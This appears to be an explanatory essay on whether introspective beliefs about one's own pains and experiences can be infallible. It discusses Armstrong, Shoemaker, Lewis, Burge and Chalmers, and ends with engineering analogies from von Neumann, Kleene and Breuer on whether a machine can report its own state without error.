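Jackson accepted step 1 of the distinct existences argument. A pain, unlike a belief, can throb and be in one's hand, and it can't be correct or incorrect as a belief can. So they are two things. But he rejected step 2. A husband is distinct from his wife, but nobody can be a husband without having a wife. An object's colour is distinct from its extension (the space it takes up), but nothing can be coloured without being extended.

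He considered whether "distinct" might mean instead that the two descriptions differ in meaning, as "I am in pain" and "I believe that I am in pain" certainly do. But one description can entail another with a different meaning, as "this is red" entails "this is not green".

Barz (2021), in *The distinct existences argument revisited*, thinks many philosophers were too quick to conclude that these replies defeated Armstrong's argument. He argues that Hume's principle is about things themselves, not things under a description. Nobody can have sunburn without the sun, because "sunburn" means a burn caused by the sun, but the same condition of the skin could have had another cause. Likewise, Prince Philip would not have been Queen Elizabeth's husband if she had never been born, but he could still have existed.

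Barz also changes what "distinct" means. The set whose members are *a*, *b* and *c* is not identical to *a*, but it could not exist without *a*. To exclude cases like this, he counts two things as distinct only if they share no parts, constituents or members. With Δ for "distinct" in this sense, the principle becomes:

∀x∀y [xΔy → ◇(x exists and y does not) ∧ ◇(y exists and x does not)]

Barz applies this to particular colours and sizes. An object with a precise shade of red and a surface area of 2.54 square centimetres could have had the same shade and a different area, or the same area and a different shade. Nothing could have a colour without having *some* extension, but he says this doesn't conflict with a principle about particular things.

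This defence saves Hume's principle by making it too weak for Armstrong's purpose. Infallibility means that nobody could believe they are in pain without having *some* pain. This is the same kind of claim as "nothing could have a colour without having some extension", so if the principle is compatible with the claim about colours, it is compatible with the claim about pain. At most, the principle shows that a particular belief could exist without the particular pain that now accompanies it.

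The example of a husband raises a similar problem. Without Elizabeth, Philip would still exist, but he would not be her husband. Perhaps the brain state that is now someone's belief that they are in pain could also exist without any pain, but it would not then be a belief that they are in pain.

Barz deals with this problem for pain itself. Armstrong defined mental states by what they typically cause, and pain typically causes the belief that one is in pain. On that definition, a state that doesn't cause the belief might not count as pain. Barz therefore rejects Armstrong's definition and takes "pain" to name a certain feeling, whatever it causes. Pain could then plausibly occur without the belief. But an argument against infallibility has to show that the belief could occur without the pain, and Barz gives no matching account of what makes a state a belief about pain.

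Barz also has to answer an objection based on Saul Kripke's view that nobody could have had different parents. If Kripke is right, Elizabeth could not have existed without her father, George VI, although they share no parts. Barz replies that in that case she could not have existed without certain primitive organisms at the beginning of evolution, which he finds absurd. But someone who already thinks that Elizabeth needed her father has little reason to find it absurd that she needed her distant ancestors too. Kripke's view would not establish infallibility, though, because even if one belief could not have existed without the pain that caused it, another belief with the same content might have a different cause.

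Barz defends only Hume's principle, and leaves open whether a belief about an experience shares parts with the experience. Jackson's remark about throbbing shows that the belief and the pain are not identical, but two things that are not identical can still share parts, as a car and its engine do. Armstrong's remark about a man eating himself has the same limitation. His scanner would provide the missing premise, that the belief and the experience share no parts, but only if introspection really is a kind of scanning. Some philosophers hold that certain beliefs contain the experiences they are about, and Shoemaker had a different reason for thinking that the two are not fully separate. *Introspection and Distinctness* points out that Armstrong and Shoemaker both based their theories on claims about distinctness, although it is hard to say exactly what either meant by it.

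### The self-blind man

Shoemaker argued against any theory on which introspection resembles perception. According to *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004), his main argument targeted a "broad perceptual model", whose two central claims are that mental states cause people's beliefs about them and that these states can exist whether or not the person knows of them.

If that were so, Shoemaker thought, a person could be *self-blind*. Such a person would be intelligent and rational, and would understand what beliefs and pains are, but could learn about their own only in the ways other people could, for example by observing their own behavior. Shoemaker argued that no such person could exist.

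Course notes from MIT explain the argument with an imaginary man called George, who is rational and self-blind. Because George is rational, he can see that there is something wrong with asserting "It's raining, but I don't believe it is," so he won't give himself away by saying it. He can also work out that he should answer yes to "Do you believe that it's raining?" whenever he would answer yes to "Is it raining?" The longer this goes on, the more George behaves like someone who knows what he believes, and Shoemaker concludes that he does know.

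Shoemaker also argued that rational people need to know their own attitudes to remove inconsistencies among them. The obvious objection is that the brain might do this automatically, without the person having any beliefs about their beliefs. One reply, given in other MIT notes, is that people sometimes act to resolve a conflict, for instance by running another experiment, which makes sense only if they believe that their beliefs conflict.

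These arguments are fairly persuasive that George knows what he believes, but *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore’s Paradox (2003)* objects that they don't show how he knows it. If he works out the right answers by reasoning about what a rational person would say, rather than by introspection, he could have self-knowledge and still be self-blind.

Armstrong was closer to Shoemaker than he seemed. He thought that someone doing a sum in their head must be aware of the stage they have reached, or they wouldn't know what to do next. He concluded that purposeful thinking requires introspection. *Armstrong’s Just-so Story about Consciousness* presents this as awkward for him. If rational thought requires people to be aware of their thoughts, that awareness begins to look like part of being rational, as a leading alternative to the self-scanning view holds.

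The argument about George is also harder to apply to pain. A person in pain has reason to look for an aspirin only if they believe that something hurts, but a baby can cry and pull its hand away without any such belief. Even if the argument works for pain, it establishes only self-intimation, which is compatible with false beliefs about pain.

### One state inside another

Shoemaker had another idea that would rule out such false beliefs. He was a *functionalist*, so he thought a mental state was whatever state has the right typical causes and effects. He distinguished the *core realisation* of a mental state from its *total realisation*. Suppose injuries cause certain neurons to fire, and this firing makes people wince. The firing is the core realisation of pain. But it makes a person wince only if the neurons are connected to the face in the right way, and the total realisation also includes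 those connections.

If a person is rational and understands what pain is, perhaps being in pain is all they need to believe that they are in pain. The brain state that realises the pain would then be part of the larger state that realises the belief, so the belief could not occur without the pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view about beliefs, on which a rational person with the right concepts who believes that it is raining thereby believes that they believe it.

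Step 1 of Armstrong's argument is false for a brain that works like this, at least if "distinct" means sharing no parts. But functionalists usually allow different physical states to play the same role. If a stray signal elsewhere in the brain had all the typical effects of believing that one is in pain, a functionalist would have reason to count it as that belief too, and it need not have any pain as a part. So Shoemaker's arrangement could make some beliefs about pain incapable of being false without ruling out all false beliefs about pain.

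### Making it true by definition

A functionalist could exclude the stray signal by defining "believing that one is in pain" so that only a person in pain can have that belief. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) explains how such a definition might work.

He imagines a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and tells a long story about what each did. The listeners don't know in advance whom the letters stand for, but they can work it out from the story. X is whoever did the things that X does in the story. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did what X, Y and Z do in the story, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. If nobody did anything close to what the detective described, the letters name no one.

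Lewis suggests that words such as "pain" and "belief" get their meanings in a similar way, with platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states, the senses and behaviour affect one another in place of the detective's story. A brain state is pain if the platitudes about pain are true of it. As with the letters in the story, either all the words for mental states refer to something or none of them do.

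Suppose one of the platitudes is that nobody believes they are in pain unless they are, and that this platitude is so important that no set of brain states that breaks it fits the theory, even approximately. Then false beliefs about pain are impossible by definition. Lewis neither accepted nor rejected these suppositions. He wanted to show that someone who defines mental states by their causes and effects can also accept infallibility, which Armstrong had denied. Bealer notes that Lewis and Shoemaker both favoured including principles of self-intimation in the theory that defines mental states.

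A man's brain might go into the state that is usually his belief that he is in pain, but not into the state that is usually his pain. Armstrong would say that the man has a false belief. Under Lewis's suppositions, the state is no longer a belief that he is in pain. And because the words for mental states either all apply to him or none do, Lewis accepts that the man "no longer is in any mental state whatever". This is very hard to believe, since the man might be planning his lunch at the time, and one misplaced signal seems a poor reason to deny that he has any plans or desires.

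Lewis could avoid this result by requiring only that *most* of the platitudes be true. The man would then still have a mind, but he would falsely believe that he is in pain. Lewis had required less in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), where he said that an experience tends "reliably" to cause awareness of itself. He also defined experiences there by their typical causes and effects, which allows for exceptions.

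Even the strict definition doesn't help the man find out whether he is in pain. He groans, takes an aspirin and insists that something hurts. If he believes that he is in pain, Lewis's definition guarantees that he is right. But his brain may instead be in a state that isn't this belief and yet has all the same effects, including his saying that he has the belief. The possible error has moved from whether he is in pain to whether he believes that he is. Jackson made the same move when he denied that the man with ice on his stomach believed he was in pain.

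Adding another platitude, that nobody believes they have this belief unless they do, would only raise the same question about the further belief. A manufacturer could likewise decide to call the number on a thermometer a "reading" only when it is correct. Its thermometers would then never give a false reading, however badly made, but customers would still have to find out whether the number on the display was a reading.

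## Can a belief contain the experience it is about?

Some judgments about one's own mind are bound to be true, and nobody had to define them that way. A person cannot think "I am thinking that water is wet" without thinking that water is wet, so the judgment makes itself true. The philosopher Tyler Burge drew attention to such judgments in 1988. A set of course notes, *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004), quotes his own example, "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration", and his description of them as *self-verifying*. ("Thinking" here only means having the thought in mind. Someone can think that water is wet in this sense without believing it.)

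Burge's judgment contains the thought it is about, whereas a thermometer's reading is separate from the temperature. If the person had thought "I am thinking that grass is green" instead, the judgment would have been about a different thought and would also have been true. They don't search their thoughts for the one about water, so they cannot pick out the wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* gives a similar example, in which someone says in inner speech that they are saying "blu-bob" to themselves.

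Burge wanted to explain how people can know what they are thinking if, as many philosophers hold, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Suppose that another planet, Twin Earth, has a liquid that seems just like water but is chemically different. When people there think "water is wet", they are thinking about that liquid. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* describes a man who moves from Earth to Twin Earth without knowing it. After some years his "water" thoughts come to be about the other liquid, although nothing seems different to him. Yet he is never wrong when he judges "I am thinking that water is wet", because the judgment contains the thought and so concerns the same liquid. But if someone tells him that he has moved back and forth several times, without saying when, he can't tell which liquid he was thinking about last year.

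Self-verification covers very few mental states. It leaves out fear, Paul Boghossian's example, because judging that one is afraid does not make one afraid. It also leaves out lasting beliefs and desires. Someone can judge that they want to live by the sea and discover after moving there that they never wanted to.

Pain seems to be left out for the same reason as fear. Thinking about water and thinking that one is thinking about water are both thinking, so it is easy to see how the second could include the first. But thinking about a headache is not having one. Boghossian (1989), however, suggested in *Content and Self-Knowledge* that people may be infallible about their sensations but are certainly not infallible about their thoughts and attitudes in general, since they deceive themselves. His reason for the first claim was that registering as pain with the person who has it seems to be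 part of what pain is. This supports self-intimation better than infallibility, since something else might also register as pain.

### Filling in the blank

Several philosophers think that a sensation can be part of a belief. Husserl held in 1913 that when people turn their attention to an experience, the resulting self-perception contains the experience and could not exist without it.

On David Papineau's *quotational* account, a person who introspects thinks "the experience: ___", and the experience itself fills the blank. Quotation works in a similar way. The sentence *The word "cat" has three letters* picks out a word by containing it. The quotation marks can't pick out the wrong word, because the sentence is about whatever word stands between them. If someone misspells it, they have quoted the misspelling. Livingston, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance*, describes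 why this idea appeals to people who think experiences are brain states. It would explain how someone can have an experience, and think about it in this way, without being able to think of it as a state of their neurons.

The foundationalist Timothy McGrew argues that a belief can contain the experience it is about through the word "this". When a person attends to an experience, such as a pain, and thinks "I am experiencing this", the experience supplies the meaning of "this". Without the experience they could not have had that belief, so they could not have had it falsely. McGrew doesn't require the person to also be aware that the thought corresponds to the pain, as Fumerton does, because the pain is already part of the thought.

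Barz reports that Brie Gertler claims what she calls "Cartesian certainty" for some introspective judgments. In her view, a person introspects an experience when it is embedded in a second mental state, and this embedding makes the second state a way of attending to the experience. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) reverses the order, with the person first attending to the experience and thereby bringing it into the belief.

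Terry Horgan and Uriah Kriegel think that having an experience already involves being aware of it, so forming a belief about it may take "little more than an act of shifting or redirecting attention" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

That "little more" may be enough to allow error. Bogardus (2011), in *What certainty teaches*, argues that if introspection is a causal chain, it can go wrong, as any causal chain can. On Kriegel's view, an experience of green is a representation of green bundled with an awareness of that representation. But when the person introspects, they also come to represent the awareness, and Bogardus points out that some causal mechanism might produce this further representation. If so, a skilled neurosurgeon could interfere with it. Awareness built into the experience therefore doesn't protect a belief about the experience from error. To be protected,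 the belief itself must contain the experience.

### What Mary learns

Chalmers gives the most detailed explanation of how this could happen. He begins with Mary, a scientist imagined by Frank Jackson, who also defended infallibility against Armstrong. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen things in black and white, until one day she sees a red tomato.

Even before this, Mary could think of the tomato experience as "the kind of experience that red things cause in people". Now she can also think of it as "this quality, whatever it is". She learns what the quality is like, which neither of these thoughts expresses, and she needs a new concept to think it. Chalmers calls this concept R.

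Mary forms R by attending to the quality and making it part of the concept. Chalmers compares the concept to something with a slot that the quality fills, and R is a concept of whatever fills the slot. Mary can then think "this quality is R", which Chalmers calls a *direct phenomenal belief*. This belief cannot be false, because "this quality" and R both come from the same act of attention to the same quality.

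The condition about one act of attention applies even when the quality attended to is the same. Suppose red fills Mary's whole visual field. She forms R by attending to the left half, then judges that the right half is R too. She is right, but she could have been wrong, because R got its content from the quality on the left. So two beliefs can have the same content even though only one is infallible.

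A critic might ask why people can't have infallible beliefs about heights in the same way. Chalmers asks us to imagine something two metres tall that looks one metre tall. If we formed a concept of a specific height, it would be a concept of one metre, because the real height can influence the concept only through how tall the thing looks. An experience of red does not have to influence Mary through a further appearance. Chalmers uses the old word "acquaintance" for this closer relation.

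His account also handles cases like Churchland's spy. Someone who expects a burn and feels something cold may believe that it is hot. Chalmers thinks that any direct belief this person forms will be about the cold quality, and true. Their mistake is to class the sensation as hot, using a concept they already had. He also replies to the worry that beliefs might lag behind a fast-changing experience, saying that the content of the concept changes as soon as the quality in the slot does.

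But Chalmers admits that "a direct phenomenal belief cannot be false" is true by definition. So far, he is like the manufacturer who calls only correct numbers "readings". For the claim to be informative, he needs to pick out these beliefs without mentioning that they are true. He suggests that a person forms a direct belief whenever they single out a quality by attending to it and then do what people normally do to form such a concept.

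This is a real improvement, but it still allows for cases like Nancy's. She stares at a coloured square, trying to single out its exact shade, and doesn't notice that the left and right halves are slightly different reds. There is no single shade to pick out, so no quality becomes part of her belief. Chalmers grants that she might think she was having a direct phenomenal belief. The guarantee applies only when people have singled out a quality, and Nancy can't tell that she hasn't. Chalmers doesn't base any of his theory of knowledge on the guarantee. He thinks direct beliefs are justified because people are acquainted with the qualities, though he makes allowances for people who are badly confused.

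### Does "this is this" tell anyone anything?

The most common complaint about beliefs that contain the experience they are about is that they are empty. "I am here" is true wherever a person thinks it, because it doesn't specify where they are. Perhaps "I am experiencing this" is safe from error for the same reason. Crispin Wright goes further and holds that nobody applies a concept unless error is possible.

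Chalmers replies that we should measure a belief's content by what it rules out. "This is this" rules out almost nothing. But Mary's belief that this quality is R would be false in any situation where she was seeing green or blue, so it rules out a great deal. He also imagines Inverted Mary, who has a brain exactly like Mary's but sees green where Mary sees red. When she sees a tomato, she forms a different concept and a different belief, even though she says the same words. (Many materialists deny that such a twin makes sense, and Chalmers is open about assuming that she does.)

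He also replies to Wright. Mary can misapply R, for instance by wrongly believing that her sister is having an R experience. Because she can misapply it, R is a genuine concept, even if one use of it is safe from error.

The same reply helps McGrew only if his "this" works like R. If "this" means "whatever I am attending to", then "I am experiencing this" rules out little except having no experience. If "this" instead includes the particular quality of the experience, the belief has as much content as Mary's.

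A belief can rule out a great deal and still be of little use to the person who has it. A traveller might copy a sign in an alphabet he can't read onto a card headed "The sign looked like this". The card would be false if the sign had looked different, so by Chalmers's measure it has plenty of content. The traveller can see the shapes clearly, but he can't use the card to find the exit until he connects them with something else he knows. Mary is better off, because knowing what red is like is worth something in itself. But a foundationalist wants to use her belief to support other beliefs, and for that purpose she is in much the same position as the traveller.

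### Could a headache be part of a belief?

The idea that an experience can be part of a belief may also rest on a misunderstanding of what beliefs are. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on introspection mentions two views that count against it. On Jerry Fodor's view, beliefs consist of concepts, and a throb is not a concept. On another view, which the article associates with Daniel Dennett and Eric Schwitzgebel, a belief is a pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that the shop is shut, for example, will tend not to walk there, and to be surprised if they see customers coming out. A throb can't be part of a tendency, even if it results from one.

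The usual reply to Fodor is that some concepts do contain experiences, as R does. But this moves the dispute from beliefs to concepts, because someone may hold that having a concept also consists in having certain dispositions. Gertler's *Renewed Acquaintance* counts this among the most direct challenges to her approach.

A more promising reply distinguishes a belief from the act of judging. A customer who hands over a scrap of cloth and says "I want paint this colour" makes a request that includes the cloth, although the customer's wish for paint does not. Likewise, an act of judging happens at a particular time, and a throb at that time could be part of it. Burge's examples are also acts of judging. This seems to be enough for infallible judgments, but knowledge that lasts until the next day requires more than a momentary act of judging.

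Even if a headache can be part of a judgment, someone without a headache might still be in a state with the same effects. Shoemaker's overlapping brain states left room for a stray signal with all the effects of the belief, and Chalmers accepts something similar in a more extreme case. He imagines a *zombie* Mary, physically just like Mary but with no experiences. He thinks her version of R would have an empty slot and no content, so she would not share Mary's belief. But she would behave exactly as Mary does, and he allows that she might think she had learned something.

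### After the experience

R disappears when the tomato is gone. Chalmers accepts that a direct phenomenal concept lasts only as long as the experience, or perhaps a few moments longer if a vivid image lingers. Some philosophers object that a concept must be something a person can use repeatedly. Chalmers replies that a person could form a concept moments before dying. That reply is fair, but it shows only that R is a concept. Anyone who plans to build other knowledge on R needs it to last.

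When Mary returns to her black-and-white room, she still knows roughly what red is like, because she has what Chalmers calls a *standing* concept of it. Standing concepts are usually coarser than direct ones. People can see tiny differences between two shades side by side, but they find it hard to recognise an exact shade later.

Mary also cannot pass R on to anyone. She could invent a word for it, but other people would understand the word only as "the quality Mary experienced when she saw the tomato", which leaves out what she learned. Schlick had this problem when he tried to write down "here now blue".

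Papineau thinks that people often recreate past experiences in imagination, so a person can fill the blank again whenever they like, even after the original experience has ended. A week after seeing the dentist, someone could think "the dentist gave me the experience: ___" and fill the blank with an imagined toothache. But an imagined toothache barely hurts, if it hurts at all. It is a different experience, so the person has to judge whether it is enough like the original, and they can get this wrong.

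Perhaps the person could draw their conclusions while the experience lasts. Suppose a woman is looking at a patch of colour near the border between red and orange. She might reason as follows, in a way Chalmers suggests.

1. This quality is R.
2. R is a shade of red.
3. So this quality is a shade of red.
4. So I am experiencing red.

Step 1 is a direct phenomenal belief. If she has singled out a shade, she can't be wrong about it. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 adds a self that has the experience, and Chalmers admits that Hume's doubts about the self still apply to that step.

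She can go wrong at step 2, where she compares the quality she is experiencing with a standing concept she already had. Chalmers thinks she needs no further evidence for this step if the two concepts have the same content. That may be right, but if the shade is really orange, their contents differ, and she may still find step 2 just as obvious. Chalmers agrees that judgments matching two such concepts can be false. So "I am experiencing red", which she might have taken for a plain report of her experience, can be false, although step 1 cannot.

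She might try to avoid step 2 by meaning less by "red". Chisholm distinguished the comparative use of "looks red", which means looking the way red things look, from the noncomparative use, which only describes the quality. If by "red" she means just the quality she is now attending to, step 4 is as safe as step 1, but it no longer implies that the patch looks anything like a tomato. Chalmers points out that even in the noncomparative use, she can still be wrong if she describes the quality with a concept she remembers from earlier experiences.

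The woman who warms up between dawn and noon faces the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that if her belief contains the feeling, the slightest change in the feeling will also change the belief. She would then know at every moment that she feels *like this*. But she was trying to find out whether she felt cold, and "cold" covers many slightly different feelings. To apply the word, she needs her own version of step 2.

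### Certainty and content

In general, comparing an experience with fewer things makes a judgment about it less likely to be wrong, but also less useful. People reason about an experience by treating it as an instance of a kind. "This is red" supports "this is probably a ripe tomato" because red things have been ripe before. A judgment that does not place the experience in a kind cannot support such inferences.

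The most extreme case is Anna Giustina's *primitive introspection*. She holds that people can be directly aware of an experience through introspection without applying any concept to it. They can't misclassify the experience because they don't classify it at all. This may well happen, as when someone attends to an odd taste and has no idea what to call it. But like Russell's acquaintance, this awareness is not a judgment, so it can't be an infallible judgment. It also faces BonJour's question of how it could give a person a reason to believe anything.

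Chalmers's direct beliefs are the best attempt to combine certainty with content, since they are claims that can't be false. Mary can draw some conclusions from hers without a step like the second one above. For example, if this quality is R, she is experiencing some quality. But this would be true whatever colour the tomato looked, so she learns nothing about the tomato from it.

A belief also cannot contain an experience that the person is not having. The belief "I am not in pain" contains no pain, and Chalmers thinks that people can be wrong about such things. Bogardus cannot accept this. He is so certain that he is not in fierce pain that he offers his certainty as evidence that he is not a brain, since a brain's introspection might be a chain of causes. Containment cannot account for this certainty, because it is about the absence of an experience.

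Burge's judgments avoid the trade-off better than the others. Someone who judges "I am thinking that water is wet" can't be wrong and also has a complete description of the thought in words other people understand. They can write it down, or notice that it conflicts with something they thought earlier. Burge thought that weighing one's reasons requires this kind of knowledge because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* explains, nobody can criticise their own thoughts without knowing what they are.

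They can do all this because we specify a thought by repeating it, which anyone with the right concepts can do, whereas nobody can repeat a headache by describing it. Burge's guarantee still lasts only as long as the thought, since a note that reads "I was thinking that water is wet" could be wrong. It also does little for a foundationalist who wants to know about the world, because being certain that one is thinking that water is wet is no reason to believe that water is wet.

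## Could a machine be built that never errs about its own state?

It is easier to see what a guarantee of truth would require in a computer, because an engineer can take it apart and see how its parts are connected, which nobody can do with a belief and a headache. Suppose a machine has a *register*, a piece of memory that holds one bit, either 0 or 1, and a *record*, a second bit that is supposed to match the register and that controls what the rest of the machine does. The machine errs about its own state when the record differs from the register. Could an engineer make such errors impossible, and not just rare?

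### Copying the bit

The obvious design is a wire that copies the register into the record. As in Armstrong's self-scanning brain, the register causes the record but is separate from it. Bogardus describes a mental version, the Read-Write Model, in which the mind has one compartment for conscious experience and another for beliefs. When the first contains the sentence "there is fierce pain", a mechanism reads it and writes "I am aware that there is fierce pain" in the second. If the neurosurgeon in his example made the mechanism write the opposite, it would seem to the patient that they were not in pain.

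A wire can fail without a surgeon's help. Let p be the probability that a copy is wrong. The engineer can make three copies and go by the majority. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are wrong, which has probability p³. Together these come to:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.01, the result is about 0.0003, so the number of errors in 10,000 readings falls from 100 to 3.

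This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If all three wires leave the register through one soldered joint, and the joint passes on the wrong bit once in 1,000 readings, the vote will be wrong at least that often, however many copies the engineer adds.

The calculation also assumes that the part that counts the votes never fails. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, dropped this assumption. These were lectures, which he published in 1956. He supposed that each part, including the voter, has some probability ε of giving the wrong output whenever it operates. The final result is then wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. The probability of this is:

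ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

If the voter fails as often as the copies do, once in 100 times, the error rate is about 0.0103. This is slightly worse than a single wire, so the added parts make the machine less accurate. If the voter fails only once in 10,000 times, the error rate is about 0.0004.

The engineer could build the whole arrangement three times, take a vote among the three results, and keep repeating this. Von Neumann calculated that if ε, the chance that a part errs, is less than 1/6, the machine's chance of error settles at about ε + 3ε² for small ε. If ε is 1/6 or more, the machine's chance of error drifts towards 1/2, and the record becomes no better than a coin toss. It never settles below ε, because the machine can't be more reliable than the last part, which produces the result. Tripling everything at each step also requires a huge number of parts. Von Neumann noted that a calculation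 160 steps long would need somewhat more parts than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

He got around the limit by carrying each bit on a large bundle of wires. A bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires are live and as 0 if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a breakdown. Extra parts keep pushing each bundle back towards the nearer extreme. If each part fails once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires breaks down in about 3 in 100 operations. With 10,000 wires, this falls to about 3 in ten billion, according to the corrected figures in a 2010 edition of the lectures.

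Von Neumann also estimated how large the bundles would have to be if the human nervous system worked this way. Assuming ten trillion parts, each operating ten times a second, with one serious error in 10,000 years, he arrived at about 28,000 lines per bundle. He thought this size reasonable for nerves but doubted that nervous systems follow such a rigid plan. According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, he was unhappy with his findings because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) later took the idea further, arguing that a computer made entirely of unreliable parts can work reliably on information held in stable memories.

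None of these error rates is zero. If each part can fail independently, thousands can fail together. For a bundle of 25,000 wires the probability is about 5 in 10²³, so nobody would expect to see it happen. If the bundle has to switch on a single lamp, the machine is again no more reliable than the switch. Foundationalists who accept fallible foundations could be content with a machine like this. But infallibility requires that a false record be impossible, and no number of copies can guarantee that.

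### Letting the register be its own record

The engineer could instead remove the wire and the record, and connect the rest of the machine directly to the register. A 1 in the register then counts as the report that the register holds 1. The report can't differ from the register, because they are the same bit. Beliefs that contain the experiences they are about are supposed to be safe from error for a similar reason.

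But if this is enough for a report, then every state counts as a report of itself. A stone's temperature would be a report of the stone's temperature that could never be wrong, yet nobody would say that the stone had learned its temperature.

In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts suggests that an outcome counts as a real observation only if it would have been different had the property been absent. This condition rules out an indicator stuck on "yes", which might be right in half of all cases "without even having to bother about making an observation". But the register meets the condition, since it would have held 0 if it had not held 1, and so does the stone.

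We can better distinguish the register from the stone by what each one does. Suppose the machine is designed to open a valve when the register holds 1. The bit then guides the machine's behaviour, as a report should, but it does so through a wire that can fail. If the valve opens when the register holds 0, the register still correctly records its own state, but the machine behaves exactly as it would with a false record. The engineer has moved the possible error from how the machine makes the report to how it uses it.

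Being right about oneself in this way also takes no skill. Suppose the bit is there to remember that a tank was full, and that in each cycle the register has one chance in 100 of flipping. Von Neumann worked out how fast such a memory fades. If ρ is the probability that the bit is still correct after s cycles, starting from a correct bit, then:

ρ − ½ = ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ

After 100 cycles, the probability that the bit correctly represents the tank has fallen to about 57%, and it keeps falling towards 50%. Gács (1986) concludes that a computer must actively maintain any information it stores, however briefly. Yet the unmaintained register is still exactly as accurate about its own contents as it was at the start.

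The contents are less definite than the design suggests. A physical register might hold a voltage, which engineers treat as 1 when high and 0 when low. The voltage can also fall in between, as can the number of live wires in von Neumann's bundles. The register is then an infallible report of *this* voltage, whatever it is. But some other part has to compare the voltage with a threshold to count it as a 1, and that part can fail. Mary's beliefs about her experience involved the same trade-off between certainty and content.

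### Reports that make themselves true

A lamp labelled "this lamp is lit" cannot give a false signal by lighting up. A printer cannot falsely print "this printer has printed something". These outputs resemble the thought "I exist" because producing them makes them true.

An engineer can do the same with the register by using an instruction that writes a 1 into it and counting the write itself as the announcement "the register now holds 1". The announcement is true whenever the write succeeds, but it gives no information about what the register held before, because the write erased that value. Similarly, a bank clerk could always be right that an account was empty if he emptied it before answering, but customers couldn't learn from him whether their accounts had been empty when they asked.

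This design makes more sense for states that a machine is supposed to choose. Someone who says "I'll have the soup" places the order by saying it, without first having to search their mind for an order. Perhaps some knowledge of one's own decisions is like this. Pain is a much less promising case, because a pain system exists to register damage that has already happened.

Even for choices, the guarantee applies only if producing the report is itself the fact reported. Suppose a single command makes a machine switch to night mode and print "switching to night mode". The switching and the printing are separate effects, so a fault could prevent the switch but not the printing, making the message false.

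The guarantee also depends on what the report means. If someone replaces the lamp's label with one that reads "this lamp is unlit", every report will be false, and nothing in the bulb prevents this. In a machine that labels its own lamps, some part has to connect each lamp with its meaning, and the engineer must ask how reliable that part is. The original lamp also never reports that it is unlit. When the bulb breaks, there is no report, so someone in the next room waiting for news of the lamp will learn nothing.

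### A program that has its own text

These designs concern single bits, but one could ask for a machine that registers everything about itself. The logician Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem*, proved in 1938, implies that a program can obtain its own full text, without reading it from outside, and then use it in any calculation. A program can therefore have a complete description of its text without needing an endless series of descriptions, each containing the next.

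The trick works in English too:

Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks: "Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole instruction, even though it contains no complete copy of itself. It has two parts, and the second quotes the first. The reader uses the quoted words twice, once to write the first part and once to write the quotation.

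Kleene's theorem extends this to any use of the text. Let Q be a procedure that takes the text of a program and some further data x, and calculates something from them. Then there is a program e whose result, when it runs on x, is the same as Q's result for e and x:

φₑ(x) = Q(e, x)

φₑ stands for the function that program e computes. A programmer can write a program that counts its own instructions or checks whether it contains a certain word.

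However, a program's text differs from its current state. A chess program's text stays the same on every move, while the contents of its memory keep changing. The program could use its text to simulate its own game from the start and work out what its memory contained at the thousandth step, but by the time it finished, it would be well past that step.

Printing the text also doesn't involve checking it. Suppose a misprint changes the first word of the English instruction to "Prunt" but leaves the quotation undamaged. A forgiving reader will still follow the instruction and write it out without the misprint, because they copy only the quoted words. In the same way, a damaged program can print the text of an undamaged one.

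### A part with too few states

Suppose a machine has eight bits of memory and uses three of them to record the state of the whole machine. The eight bits can be in 2⁸ = 256 different states, but the three-bit record can be in only 2³ = 8. Each state of the record therefore corresponds, on average, to 32 states of the machine, so the record cannot distinguish all 256, however the machine is wired.

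Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a general version of this result for any observer, whether or not it stores information in bits. With its premises spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The observer is part of the system it observes.
2. What the observer can tell about the system at a given time depends only on the observer's own state at that time.
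3. The whole system can be in two different states while the observer is in the same state.
4. So the observer cannot distinguish all the present states of the system.

According to Breuer, this is true in both classical and quantum physics, and whether or not chance plays a part in how the system changes. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, explains why the third premise is obvious in classical physics. The observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system, meaning that it can vary in fewer independent ways. (Mayburov disputes what Breuer inferred about quantum measurement, but not the theorem.)

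The argument applies to the one-bit register and its copied record, which together have four possible states. When the record holds 1, the register may hold 1 or 0, so the record alone isn't enough to tell whether the copy is correct. If the engineer made mismatches physically impossible, only two states would remain, and a record of 1 would guarantee a register of 1. Breuer's theorem allows this. It implies only that if mismatches are possible, the record alone isn't enough to detect them.

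Another argument is that a machine has more properties than it can represent. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, appeals to a generalised version of Cantor's theorem, which implies that a system with more than one property cannot express all its properties. In the eight-bit machine, a yes-or-no property holds in some of the 256 states and not in the others. There are 2²⁵⁶ such properties, so the machine could not have a separate state to stand for each, even if it used its entire memory. Svozil also points out that an observer inside a system has to interact with whatever it observes and so changes it. In ordinary memory chips, for example, reading a bit can erase it, and the chip must then write it back.

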